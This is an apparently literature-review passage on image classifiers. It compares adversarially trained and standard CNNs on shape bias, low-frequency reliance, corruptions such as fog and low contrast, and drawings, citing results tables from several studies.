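The effect of fine detail on a model doesn't depend only on the detail's frequency. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unaltered photographs that a robust ResNet-50 classifies correctly and a standard one doesn't. With an ℓ2 training budget of 1, the robust model alone was right on 2,140 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and the standard model alone was right on 5,002. The team suspected that fine detail was misleading the standard model, so they removed everything above 50 cycles per image. The standard model then classified 31.8% of the 2,140 photographs correctly.

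They next combined the fine detail from these photographs with the coarse structure of other photographs, which both models classified correctly. If the detail had a fixed meaning for the network, the network should have given the combined images the same wrong label. It did so in only 0.17% of pairs, barely above the 0.1% expected from random guesses among 1,000 classes. When they recombined a photograph's own fine detail and coarse structure, the network gave the wrong label again 99.9% of the time.

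Small shifts also had a large effect. Cropping each photograph by 2% and enlarging it back to its original size removed 738 of the 2,140 photographs from the set and added 873 others. Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine detail misleads the network only when it lines up with particular structures in the image. A power spectrum can't capture this because it records the strength of each wave but not its position.

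The evidence for alignment is weaker than the grafting result suggests. The standard model got every photograph in the set wrong, so any small change could only raise its accuracy, and many of these answers may have been close calls. Grafting also replaces the entire coarse image, not just its alignment with the fine detail. Painting over a 2% border, which doesn't move the rest of the picture, restored correct answers too. The results do show that the same fine detail can decide the answer in one photograph and have almost no influence in another. A model with one fixed weight per frequency can't reproduce this unless the first answer was already close.

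## Are shape bias, low-frequency reliance and robustness one property or three?

Shape bias, low-frequency reliance and robustness (in this section, resistance to adversarial attacks) are three separate properties. Adversarial training increases all of them, but other methods can raise shape bias without making a model harder to attack, or shift a model towards low frequencies with little gain in robustness. The best evidence comes from experiments that change one property and measure the others.

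### Blurring the test images

Earlier researchers used Imagen, a text-to-image generator, as a classifier and found that it had a shape bias of 99% and a record error consistency with people of 0.31. They suspected the cause was learning to generate images, or the noise involved in that training. But Imagen also shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine detail. Wolff and colleagues followed up by changing only the images a network receives.

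To test whether the shrinking was enough, Wolff and colleagues blurred or shrank the model-vs-human images and gave them to OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, a large vision transformer trained to match images with captions. They did not change the model's weights.

| | Shape bias | Error consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 60% | 0.28 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91% | 0.35 | 75% |
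| OpenCLIP, 2.5-pixel blur | 96% | 0.37 | 72% |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.31 | 71% |
| People | 96% | 0.43 | 72% |

Shape bias kept rising with stronger blur, while error consistency peaked and then fell. With a 3-pixel blur, a standard ResNet-101 reached a shape bias of 80%, compared with 70% for Chen and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50. Removing fine detail from the input is therefore enough to make a network classify images by shape, even if it has learned nothing new about shape.

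Some of the gain in error consistency may reflect lower accuracy, since the blur brought the model's accuracy down to the human level and a gap in accuracy between model and humans limits the score. A model that made no errors, for example, would score 0. Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest possible error consistency on this benchmark is 0.674, which would require an accuracy of 67%.

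Their explanation is that blur gives the model roughly the image that people received. The contrast sensitivity function describes how faint a striped pattern of each frequency can be before a person stops seeing it. With unlimited time, people are most sensitive to middle frequencies, but when the pattern appears only briefly, the peak shifts towards lower ones. People in the model-vs-human experiments saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. At that duration the function resembles a low-pass filter, so they may have missed much of the fine detail that the models could use.

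Wolff and colleagues adapted a published formula for human contrast sensitivity to a 200-millisecond flash and looked for the Gaussian blur that matched it best. A blur of about 2.5 pixels did, the same as the blur that gave the highest error consistency. This match is less impressive than it sounds because they weighted each frequency by its typical power in photographs, which puts about two thirds of the weight below 3 cycles per image, though they report that the exact weighting made little difference. A better test was to filter the images with the human sensitivity curve, which wasn't fitted to anyone's answers on the benchmark. The error consistency was then 0.365, practically the same as with the best blur.

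The result is hard to reconcile with Subramanian and colleagues' noise experiments, which found a human band of 28 to 56 cycles per image. In a 224-pixel image, a 2.5-pixel blur halves the strength of patterns at about 17 cycles and reduces it to 2% at 40 cycles, the centre of that band. Viewing time may explain part of the difference, since people in the noise experiments could look for as long as they liked.

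Wolff and colleagues didn't attack the blurred models. Other researchers have found that putting a low-pass layer in front of a network can improve its robustness, but Shao and colleagues point out that the layer also changes the gradients an attacker follows. An attack may fail because those gradients make its search less effective, rather than because the network has become harder to fool.

### Blurring the training images

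Blur has a much smaller effect on shape bias when it is in the training images. In *Does training with blurred images bring convolutional neural networks closer to humans*, Yoshihara, Fukiage and Nishida (2023) trained AlexNet on 40,517 photographs from 16 everyday classes. They compared four schedules, with eight networks for each: sharp images only, blurred images only, an equal mixture, and blurred images that gradually became sharp, as an infant's vision does.

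The networks trained on the mixture tolerated blur about as well as people did, even at strengths not used in training. Gradually sharpening the training images hardly helped, perhaps because the last third of training used only sharp images. Shape bias rose most in the networks trained only on blurred images and slightly in those trained on the mixture, but stayed far below the human level. In networks trained on 1,000 classes instead of 16, blur made little difference to shape bias, although those networks rarely recognised either the shape or the texture in a cue-conflict image.

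Blur training also didn't improve the networks' use of an object's overall layout. Covering alternate tiles of a photograph in grey leaves the layout visible, and people lose little accuracy. The networks lost much more, whichever training schedule they had followed. Replacing the first layer with fixed filters modelled on V1 didn't change any of these results.

Training on the mixture did change the networks internally. Their first-layer filters were tuned to lower frequencies, and later layers responded similarly to the sharp and blurred versions of a photograph. In the first layer, the average correlation between the two responses was 0.84, compared with 0.76 after training on sharp images only, and the gap widened in later layers. These networks had learned features that survive blurring, but they could still use texture when a sharp test image contained it. Blurring the test image removes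 the texture, which is probably why it has so much more effect.

### A staged visual diet

Limiting contrast during training raises shape bias much more than blur does. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, built a training schedule from measurements of human eyesight between birth and the age of 25. Early in training, images are blurred, nearly colourless and missing their faintest patterns. All three limits ease as the network "ages". The contrast limit deletes every wave pattern with less power than a threshold T:

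T = P × β × (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

P is the power of the strongest pattern in the image, t is the simulated age in months, and C is contrast sensitivity at that age, on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how quickly it falls. With β = 0.0001 and C close to 0, a "newborn" network loses every pattern with less than about a ten-thousandth of the strongest one's power. Most of these are high-frequency, because fine detail is usually faint, but strong patterns remain at any frequency.

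Lu and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, a collection of 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories, and tried the three limits separately and together:

| Limits during training | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| Blur | 41% |
| Blur and colour | 44% |
| Contrast | 73% |
| Blur, colour and contrast | 85% |

(These are medians over the 16 shape classes, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from other studies.)

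The small effect of blur agrees with Yoshihara and colleagues' findings. The order of the images also mattered. When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was lower for most of the training. A stricter version of the schedule reached 90% shape bias, and a milder one reached 70%. The milder version classified 65.0% of ordinary ecoset photographs correctly, slightly more than the 63.0% for the network trained without limits. Shape bias can therefore rise a lot without the loss of accuracy seen in adversarial training.

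The adversarially trained network in this comparison had a lower shape bias than the networks trained on the schedule, and it grouped pictures by scene instead of by shape. Lu and colleagues tested the grouping with pictures in which the elements of a scene, such as the buildings of a medieval village, together form the hidden outline of an unrelated object, such as a teapot. They mapped the pictures, placing them close together if they produced similar activity in a network's last hidden layer.

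Such maps can distort distances, and the comparison shows one adversarially trained network without giving its budget, even though shape bias rises with the budget. The recognition scores are firmer evidence that cue-conflict scores measure something other than this skill. A network trained on ImageNet with the strictest schedule named the hidden shape in 36.2% of the pictures, compared with 8.7% for a standard ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 trained on restyled images, which is among the most shape-biased networks on the cue-conflict test, named it in only 14.3%.

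Robustness also rose, but only against tiny perturbations. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.001, the standard network classified 11% of images correctly, and the network trained with all three limits classified 39% correctly. That budget is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image and a sixteenth of the usual test budget of 4/255. As expected, adversarially trained networks did well against attacks that use a network's own gradients.

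Of the three limits, limiting contrast increased both robustness and shape bias the most, possibly because it hides faint features from the network early on. By the linear argument, those features are the easiest for an adversary to reverse. If so, shape bias and robustness rose together because both depend on the same change in the training images, and neither needs to have caused the other.

### Matching brain recordings

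The experiments so far change shape bias or the input. Shao and colleagues changed frequency reliance to see whether it could explain the robustness of their brain-matched ResNet-18s. They matched one network to each of seven brain areas, from V1 to the temporal-occipital cortex, and the networks matched to later areas were generally harder to attack. Networks matched to random signals, or to scans recorded for different photographs, showed no such gain.

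Robustness in these networks was almost perfectly correlated with reliance on the human band, but that correlation was based on only ten networks. When Shao and colleagues steered new networks towards the band, robustness fell. Steering towards low frequencies helped slightly at best. They used five training runs per condition and seven ℓ∞ attack budgets from 1/255 to 7/255.

A slight gain in robustness might still have mattered if the shift towards low frequencies had also been slight, so the team trained two more low-frequency networks with the same recipe as the brain-matched ones. The first learned from images in which only frequencies below 3.5 cycles kept their structure. It moved about twice as far towards low frequencies as the brain-matched networks, but wasn't more robust than any of them. The second used a mixture of wider and narrower low-pass filters and moved up to four times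 as far. It was only as robust as the network matched to the lateral occipital area, whose reliance on low frequencies had hardly changed.

Low frequencies seem to matter somewhat for robustness. When Shao and colleagues scrambled only the patterns below 3.5 cycles in the training images, robustness fell more than when they scrambled only the human band. A network may need usable coarse structure to resist attacks, but having it isn't enough, since training on filtered images, including ordinary blurred ones, gave no robustness benefit.

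Their explanation is that steering changes which frequencies a network uses but not what it extracts from them. As evidence, they compared which photographs produced similar activity in each network and in the brain. The steered networks stayed close to the standard one on this measure, with a modest gain for one low-frequency condition, while the brain-matched networks resembled V1 and V4 (a later visual area) much more closely.

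There are two reasons for caution. Training on scrambled images is a crude way to change a network, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that building frequency preferences into the architecture might work better. They also studied networks whose robustness came from brain scans, and frequency could matter more in adversarially trained networks.

### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper compared 48 already trained networks instead of intervening on one property. All are ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet without extra data, so architecture can't explain any differences between them. Fifteen came from the adversarial training procedure, including one with a perturbation budget of zero.

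Their low-frequency score is a network's accuracy on images that keep only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of frequencies, averaged and divided by its accuracy on intact images. A score of 1 would mean that losing the finer detail cost nothing. For robustness, they used a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5/255. The attack is weak because standard models would otherwise score close to zero. These are some of the results:

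| Training | Shape bias | Low-frequency score | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 21% | 0.63 | 76.2% | 18.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | 24% | 0.67 | 75.6% | 46.9% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | 34% | 0.72 | 74.1% | 61.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 48% | 0.75 | 70.4% | 64.4% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 5 | 69% | 0.78 | 56.1% | 53.6% |
| Restyled images only | 81% | 0.56 | 60.2% | 12.3% |
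| Distorted and blended images (DeepAugment and AugMix) | 52% | 0.84 | 75.8% | 40.4% |
| Newer standard recipe (torchvision V2) | 17% | 0.66 | 80.3% | 39.9% |

The network trained on restyled images had the highest shape bias of all 48 networks, but it depended less on low frequencies than the standard network and was easier to attack. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix produced a higher low-frequency score than adversarial training did at any budget. The resulting shape bias was similar to that of the adversarially trained network with a budget of 1, but accuracy under attack was 24 points lower. The newer standard recipe more than doubled accuracy under attack, while shape bias fell slightly.

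Within adversarial training, shape bias and accuracy under attack don't grow at the same rate. A training budget of 0.05 raised accuracy under attack by 28 points and shape bias by 3. Between budgets of 1 and 5, shape bias rose by another 21 points while accuracy under attack fell by 11. That fall is due to lower accuracy in general, because accuracy under attack rose from 91% to 96% of ordinary accuracy. A stronger test attack would also favour the larger budgets. The attack used had a step size four times its own budget, so each step pushed pixel values to the limit, and a finer search might have fooled some networks more often.

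Gavrikov and Keuper mainly asked whether any of these biases predicts how well a network generalises. They measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, on damaged or unusually difficult ones, on drawings and other renditions, and under adversarial attack. No bias predicted all four. Shape bias correlated with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the low-frequency score correlated only with robustness to attack.

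The adversarially trained networks strongly influenced these correlations. Among them, a higher low-frequency score was associated with worse results on ordinary and damaged photographs, while among the other networks it was associated with better results on everything except ordinary photographs. These trends largely cancelled out when Gavrikov and Keuper combined the two groups. Robustness to attack peaked at a shape bias of about 50% and then declined among the adversarially trained networks, but had no significant correlation with shape bias among the others. The most robust networks in the collection were all adversarially trained, so any property that adversarial training changes will tend to look related to robustness.

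Gavrikov and Keuper also found opposite trends when they repeated the noise test for frequency bands with all of ImageNet's validation photographs. Networks with wider bands were more robust to attack but did worse on ordinary and damaged photographs. Adversarial training again widened the band, from 5.7 octaves to at least 7.4 for all ℓ2 budgets from 0.25 upwards, according to their full results. A 224-pixel image holds only about seven octaves, so noise at almost any frequency disturbs these networks. Gavrikov and Keuper set each network's threshold relative to its own accuracy on low-contrast images, so the widening can't be due only to robust networks starting closer to a fixed threshold, although a smaller margin on each image could still contribute.

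The 15 adversarially trained networks differ only in perturbation norm and budget, so they are much more alike than the other networks. Gavrikov and Keuper therefore say that they can neither prove nor rule out a causal link from this collection.

### Which links are causal?

Adversarial training causes all three changes. The networks in the budget series share an architecture, a dataset and a training procedure, and their scores shift as the budget grows. Most likely, resisting an adversary makes a network give less weight to faint features, many of which are fine detail, and the network then picks up less of the texture in a cue-conflict image. Wolff and colleagues' blur experiment supports the second step, since removing fine detail was enough to shift a fixed network's answers towards shape. Nobody in these studies tested both steps together by restoring an adversarially trained network's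 sensitivity to fine detail and checking whether its shape bias fell.

The reverse effects are absent or weak. Training on restyled images produces a very high shape bias but no robustness, so shape bias alone doesn't cause robustness. Low-frequency reliance is at most a weak cause, since Shao and colleagues gained little robustness from very large shifts toward low frequencies.

Low-frequency reliance and shape bias are correlated across the 48 networks (0.66). But the network trained on restyled images has one without the other, and training on blurred images changes shape bias only a little, so the link depends on how a network came to rely on low frequencies. The proposed link between the human band and robustness has the least support, because steering networks towards that band made them easier to attack, even though the two are almost perfectly correlated.

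## Why do robust models fail on fog, low contrast and noise?

Robust models recognise very few objects in fog or at low contrast, and most of those trained on ImageNet are also less accurate than standard models on random noise. The leading explanation is that fog and contrast changes mainly affect the low frequencies on which robust models depend. This fits the CIFAR-10 results well but the ImageNet results less well, because it predicts that robust models should be more accurate than standard ones on noise. Some other corruptions, such as pixelation, harm robust models less than standard ones, so an average over many corruptions hides most of the pattern.

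### Gains and losses by type of damage

Gavrikov and colleagues tested their networks on the twelve graded manipulations in the model-vs-human set. The table gives WideResNet-50-2's accuracy on some of these, averaged over the strengths at which people scored above 20%.

| Manipulation | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 budget 3 | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 82.4% | 35.6% | 33.1% | 66.1% |
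| Uniform noise | 42.3% | 28.3% | 25.9% | 55.4% |
| Rotation | 75.4% | 65.2% | 65.5% | 84.5% |
| High-pass filter | 34.9% | 28.4% | 30.9% | 46.4% |
| Low-pass filter | 40.6% | 41.0% | 38.1% | 56.1% |
| Phase scrambling | 51.0% | 53.2% | 54.7% | 55.1% |
| Eidolon I | 51.0% | 67.3% | 65.8% | 60.8% |
| Eidolon II | 54.7% | 60.0% | 56.1% | 58.3% |
| Eidolon III | 54.2% | 64.0% | 59.2% | 63.9% |

The standard network did better than people on low-contrast images, but after adversarial training it did far worse than they did. The result was the opposite for Eidolon distortions, which move small pieces of an image out of place but keep its coarse layout. The ℓ2-trained network matched or beat people on all three versions of these distortions.

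The robust network's loss on rotated images may be partly a general loss of accuracy, because it is about 13% of the standard network's score, the same proportion as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The loss on low-contrast images is 57%, which is much too large to explain this way.

Gavrikov and colleagues suggest that differences in frequency spectrum explain which image manipulations lower robust models' scores. Adversarial images have nearly the same spectrum as ordinary photographs, so training on them could make a network worse at images with different spectra. They report a "consistent decay" on six manipulations, including low-pass filtering, but their low-pass results are mixed. Accuracy rose slightly in the ℓ2-trained WideResNet-50-2 and ResNet-50, and fell in the ℓ2-trained ResNet-18 and in every ℓ∞-trained network that has a standard version for comparison. Phase scrambling,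 which shifts the positions of an image's wave patterns, is another exception. By their analysis, phase-scrambled images also differ in spectrum from ordinary photographs, yet both robust versions of WideResNet-50-2 did better on them than the standard version.

### ImageNet-C, one corruption at a time

In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen and colleagues tested their three pairs of networks on ImageNet-C, again using only photographs that both versions of a network classified correctly before the images were corrupted. Adversarial training lowered mean accuracy from 56.9% to 48.8% in ResNet-50 and from 58.3% to 38.8% in GoogLeNet, but raised it from 35.1% to 44.9% in AlexNet.

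Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tested an ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 on the full benchmark. Its mean accuracy was 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for a standard one. The two studies agree closely on which corruptions do the most harm:

| Corruption | Standard (Chen and colleagues) | Robust (Chen and colleagues) | Standard (Rusak and colleagues) | Robust (Rusak and colleagues) |
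|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 64.5% | 3.7% | 45.8% | 5.8% |
| Contrast | 61.5% | 3.4% | 39.1% | 7.8% |
| Brightness | 91.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 51.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 45.7% | 33.6% | 29.3% | 20.5% |
| Defocus blur | 52.4% | 37.4% | 38.7% | 21.4% |
| Glass blur | 24.9% | 50.9% | 26.8% | 30.8% |
| Pixelation | 71.1% | 83.8% | 44.8% | 53.4% |
| JPEG compression | 82.7% | 86.6% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

Fog and contrast account for nearly all of the overall drop in accuracy in Chen and colleagues' robust ResNet-50. On the other 13 corruptions, the standard network averages 56.0% and the robust one 54.9%. A larger adversarially trained network, the ResNet-152 tested by Rusak and colleagues, also failed on fog, recognising 4.6% of foggy images compared with 49.1% for its standard counterpart.

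AlexNet's improvement comes almost entirely from noisy images. The standard version recognised about 10% of them and the robust version 54%. Average accuracy on the other 12 corruptions barely changed (41% to 43%), and accuracy in fog fell from 27.7% to 1.6%.

The smooth filters described earlier may help AlexNet with noise, but smoothness alone isn't enough to make a network robust to it. Adversarial training also made GoogLeNet's filters much smoother, yet its accuracy on noisy images fell from about 50% to 25%.

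### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a corruption's frequencies determine whether adversarial training helps. As in their analysis of attacks, they took the spectrum of the difference between each original CIFAR-10 image and its altered version. They then measured how much of its power lay at high frequencies:

high-frequency share = power of the high-pass-filtered difference / total power of the difference

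Random noise has equal power at all frequencies, so it contains far more fine detail than a photograph. Many kinds of blur mostly remove fine detail. Fog and lower contrast mainly change low frequencies.

On CIFAR-10, the robust network's gains and losses in accuracy followed this measure. It was 82.8% accurate on shot noise (the grain of a photograph taken in poor light), compared with 67.7% for a standard network, and 80.2% accurate on glass blur, compared with 56.8%. It did worse than the standard network in fog (72.6% compared with 90.0%) and at low contrast (77.0% compared with 82.3%).

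The robust network does better than the standard network on one of the two usual summary scores and worse on the other. Mean accuracy over all 15 corruptions rose from 77.3% to 81.0%, but mean corruption error worsened from 100 to 108. Here, mean corruption error is calculated by dividing by the standard network's errors, not AlexNet's. Because the standard network made few errors in fog, the robust network made 2.7 times as many, and that ratio outweighs its large gains on noise.

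A smooth haze such as fog could affect a network that relies on broad patches of light and dark much more than one that relies on fine differences. Suppose one filter adds two neighbouring pixels and another subtracts one from the other. If fog brightens both pixels by 0.3, the sum rises by 0.6 but the difference doesn't change.

The best evidence for the frequency explanation comes from networks without adversarial training. Yin and colleagues put a fixed filter in front of a ResNet-50 and trained it on ImageNet:

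| Filter | Ordinary images | Fog | Contrast | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Pixelation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 57.2% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 50.2% | 58.3% |
| Low-pass | 70.8% | 40.3% | 34.7% | 49.0% | 58.0% | 67.9% |
| High-pass | 75.0% | 64.6% | 49.1% | 39.8% | 44.1% | 52.4% |

Forcing the network to use low frequencies made it worse on fog and low contrast but better on the other corruptions, and forcing it to use high frequencies did the reverse. Changing which frequencies a network receives is therefore enough to produce the predicted trade-off.

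Adversarially trained ImageNet networks don't show the same trade-off. They do worse than standard ones on defocus blur and usually on noise, where the low-pass network did better. They also lose much more in fog, about 40 points for Rusak and colleagues' ResNet-50 compared with 17 for the low-pass network. A stronger filter might increase the loss in fog, but it wouldn't obviously explain why noise and defocus blur become harder. Yin and colleagues couldn't have seen this mismatch because they didn't test an adversarially trained network on ImageNet.

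### What a spectrum leaves out

Frequency alone doesn't explain why networks fail on fog. When Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with the same spectrum as fog, its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 90.9% in the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% in the thickest. This happened even though the training made the network more resistant to individual low-frequency waves, as intended.

Yin and colleagues suggest that networks can easily learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because so much of the information in photographs is at low frequencies. Li and colleagues point instead to fog's particular spatial structure, which a power spectrum doesn't capture.

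Lower contrast is an even less obvious case of a low-frequency corruption. It moves every pixel towards the average brightness by the same proportion:

new value = average + c × (old value − average)

Lowering the contrast with c = 0.1 shrinks every wave pattern in the image, coarse or fine, to a tenth of its strength. The difference between the original and the altered image is a fainter, inverted copy of the original, so it has the same mix of frequencies. It counts as low-frequency only because photographs are themselves mostly low-frequency. Since the balance between coarse and fine structure stays the same, it is unclear why a network that prefers coarse structure should lose more accuracy.

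A more direct explanation may be that adversarial training discourages responses to small differences, and at low contrast all differences are small. If c = 0.05 and every pixel in the original was within 160 brightness steps of the average, every pixel is now within 8 steps of it. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could then turn the image a uniform grey, and could do the same to an equally faint photograph of something else with the same average. No classifier can label both photographs correctly under this attack, because it gives the grey image only one label.

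Adversarial training doesn't require networks to resist perturbations on such faint images, since almost all ImageNet photographs have full contrast. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) noted this when it found that standard networks tolerated contrast changes less well than people. But a network that learns to ignore differences of a few intensity levels in normal photographs may also ignore them when the image contains nothing else. None of these studies tested this idea on robust models. One test would be to stretch the contrast back before classification, which the 2017 paper proposed as a remedy for standard networks.

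### Lower accuracy and small budgets

Li and colleagues offer two other reasons for the poor results on ImageNet. They found that adversarially trained models did better than standard ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but both of their adversarially trained ImageNet models did worse than the standard one on ImageNet-C. They suggest that these two models were too inaccurate on ordinary photographs. They also argue that resistance to attack is harder to achieve on ImageNet, and that the models therefore can't handle changes as large as common corruptions.

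The robust network's low accuracy on clean images must lower its scores somewhat, but it doesn't explain the pattern. Chen and colleagues removed most of its effect by choosing photographs that both networks classified correctly, yet accuracy in fog was still 64% for the standard network and 4% for the robust one. The robust network may have been less confident on those photographs, which would make its answers easier to change. But then most corruptions should have hurt it more than the standard network, and it did better on pixelation, JPEG compression and glass blur.

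Corruptions are much larger than the changes used in adversarial training. The Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 150,528 pixel values, that gives an ℓ2 length of about 31 to 147 before the values are clipped to the 0 to 1 range, which is 10 to 49 times a training budget of 3.

Random noise does less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same length, though. In a linear classifier with weights w, noise with standard deviation σ typically moves the weighted sum by σ‖w‖₂, while an ℓ2 adversary with budget ε moves it by ε‖w‖₂. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.38 therefore does about as much harm as an adversarial perturbation of length 0.38, even though the noise is hundreds of times longer. A linear classifier trained with a budget of 3 should withstand it easily. But most robust ImageNet models do worse on noise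 than standard ones, so deep networks evidently don't behave like linear classifiers here.

If the budget were merely too small, a larger one should help. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with a range of ℓ2 budgets:

| ℓ2 budget | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
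| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| Contrast | 76.4% | 72.3% | 65.9% | 63.5% | 50.5% | 44.0% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Pixelation | 76.7% | 82.0% | 88.8% | 89.9% | 86.5% | 81.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy on fog and low-contrast images falls steadily as the perturbation budget grows, so larger budgets of this kind would not solve the problem. The loss begins at a budget of 0.01, where accuracy on brightened images has hardly changed, which is further evidence that it isn't a side effect of lower accuracy in general. A budget of 0.01 is also far too small to turn even a very faint CIFAR-10 image plain grey, so the argument from faint images can't explain why the loss starts there, though it may explain part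 of its growth.

### Small budgets help on CIFAR-10

Kireev and colleagues' main result is that adversarial training with a small perturbation budget improves accuracy on corrupted images. Earlier studies mostly found that adversarial training did little for this accuracy or reduced it, but they used published models whose budgets were chosen to resist attacks. A budget of 0.1 raised average accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by almost nine points and lowered accuracy on ordinary images only from 95.1% to 93.6%. A small budget also helped under ℓ∞, where 1/255 gave 82.7% on corrupted images and the usual 8/255 gave 73.8%, slightly below standard training.

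This improvement extends well beyond the training budget of 0.1, since the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C are about ten times larger. But in Kireev and colleagues' own figures, average accuracy on weather corruptions fell slightly, from 86.3% to 85.8%, although they write that adversarial training helped with every group of corruptions. Gains on snow and frost nearly made up for the loss on fog.

They also explain why training on small adversarial changes can work better than training on random noise. In an image with thousands of pixel values, random noise of a given strength nearly always has about the same overall size, so a network trained only on noisy images can do worse on smaller changes, or on images with no change at all. Adversarial training covers every change up to the size limit. When Kireev and colleagues left half of the training images free of noise, accuracy on corrupted images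 rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, slightly above that of the adversarially trained network, although the test itself includes Gaussian noise.

On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, adversarial training with the best ℓ2 budget raised average accuracy on corrupted images only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.9% at the highest corruption level but fell from 70.9% to 70.1% at the lowest. The large gain on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor predictor of the gain on larger images. In 2023, Liu and colleagues similarly found across 55 ImageNet models that, for a given architecture, adversarial training made networks harder to attack but worse on most of the altered or unusual image sets in their benchmark.

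When Li and colleagues trained networks behind a fixed layer of blur, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was again highest at a moderate setting. When they plotted accuracy against the reversal frequency from their hybrid-image test, most of the adversarially trained networks lay close to the same curve as the networks trained with blur. This suggests that adversarial training and blur help for a similar reason on CIFAR-10, and that adversarial training often goes past the point of highest accuracy.

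Moderate blur also worked best on ImageNet-C, but the other networks lay further from the curve there. Li and colleagues conclude that a simple division into low and high frequencies describes models trained on larger images less accurately. Their ImageNet blur networks also started from a standard ResNet-50 instead of being trained from scratch, so they may have kept some of its original biases.

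### Changing the adversary

Two methods train on adversarial images without the usual large drop in accuracy on fog, so this kind of training doesn't always cause the drop. One is AdvProp, which Kireev and colleagues included in their comparison. It trains on both ordinary and adversarial images but keeps separate normalisation statistics (the averages a network uses to rescale the activity of its units) for each. On CIFAR-10, AdvProp scored 88.2% on fog, almost the same as standard training, and 82.9% on corruptions overall. It still lost about eight points on contrast.

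The other is Rusak and colleagues' adversarial noise training. A second network learns to produce the noise that most confuses the classifier, but it doesn't receive the image as input, and its noise can't form patterns wider than three pixels. Half of the training images stay clean. The noise has an ℓ2 length of 70, more than 20 times the typical limit for adversarial perturbations, yet the resulting ResNet-50 kept its accuracy on ordinary photographs. Its mean accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39% to 50%, while its accuracy on fog fell only from 46% to 44% and on contrast rose from 39% to 41%. Ordinary adversarial training may make networks perform poorly in fog because its perturbations can form broad patterns fitted to each photograph. The clean images in each batch could also explain some of the difference.

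Both methods alter the whole training procedure, so they don't isolate the cause. But they fit a more general finding that networks become robust to the specific changes they are trained on, not to image damage in general. Geirhos and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained networks directly on distorted images. The networks beat people on the exact distortion used in training, but training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, didn't help with uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues later got better transfer from carefully tuned Gaussian noise, which raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on non-noise corruptions from 42.3% to 47.1%. They note that the 2018 study used much stronger noise.

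*Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) improves on other adversarial training methods at every severity of CIFAR-10-C when results are averaged over 19 corruptions. That average could hide a loss in fog or at low contrast, as earlier averages did.

In *From Snow to Rain* (2026), the adversary searches for the most harmful version of a simulated corruption, such as snow, instead of altering pixels within a small budget. Under the heaviest snow, a network trained with AugMix, a method that blends several distorted copies of each image, fell to about 55% accuracy. Networks trained with a model of the corruption were substantially more accurate. For two of the methods, training on the heaviest snow gave 2 to 3 points more accuracy in that snow than training on lighter snow did, but training on lighter snow gave better-calibrated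 confidence when the damage was mild.

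## Why do robust models still fail on drawings, silhouettes and restyled images?

Robust models recognise far fewer drawings than people do because standard models recognise few to begin with, and adversarial training barely improves on that. It helps more with filled silhouettes, though people still do better. People find restyled photographs hard too, and some robust models recognise more of them than people do. Robust models probably fail on drawings mainly because thin lines contain little coarse structure and because networks respond more to pieces of contour than to how an object's parts fit together.

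### Where people are ahead

The model-vs-human set includes sketches, edge drawings, filled silhouettes and photographs repainted in the style of a painting. Gavrikov and colleagues report the share of each type that their networks classified correctly. The robust versions below were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 or an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

| Network | Restyled | Silhouettes | Sketches | Edge drawings |
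|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 36.0% | 41.9% | 59.0% | 18.1% |
| ResNet-18, robust (ℓ2) | 39.5% | 61.3% | 51.1% | 27.5% |
| WideResNet-50-2, standard | 36.5% | 56.9% | 64.1% | 28.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2, robust (ℓ2) | 42.9% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 28.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2, robust (ℓ∞) | 46.6% | 63.8% | 61.9% | 30.6% |
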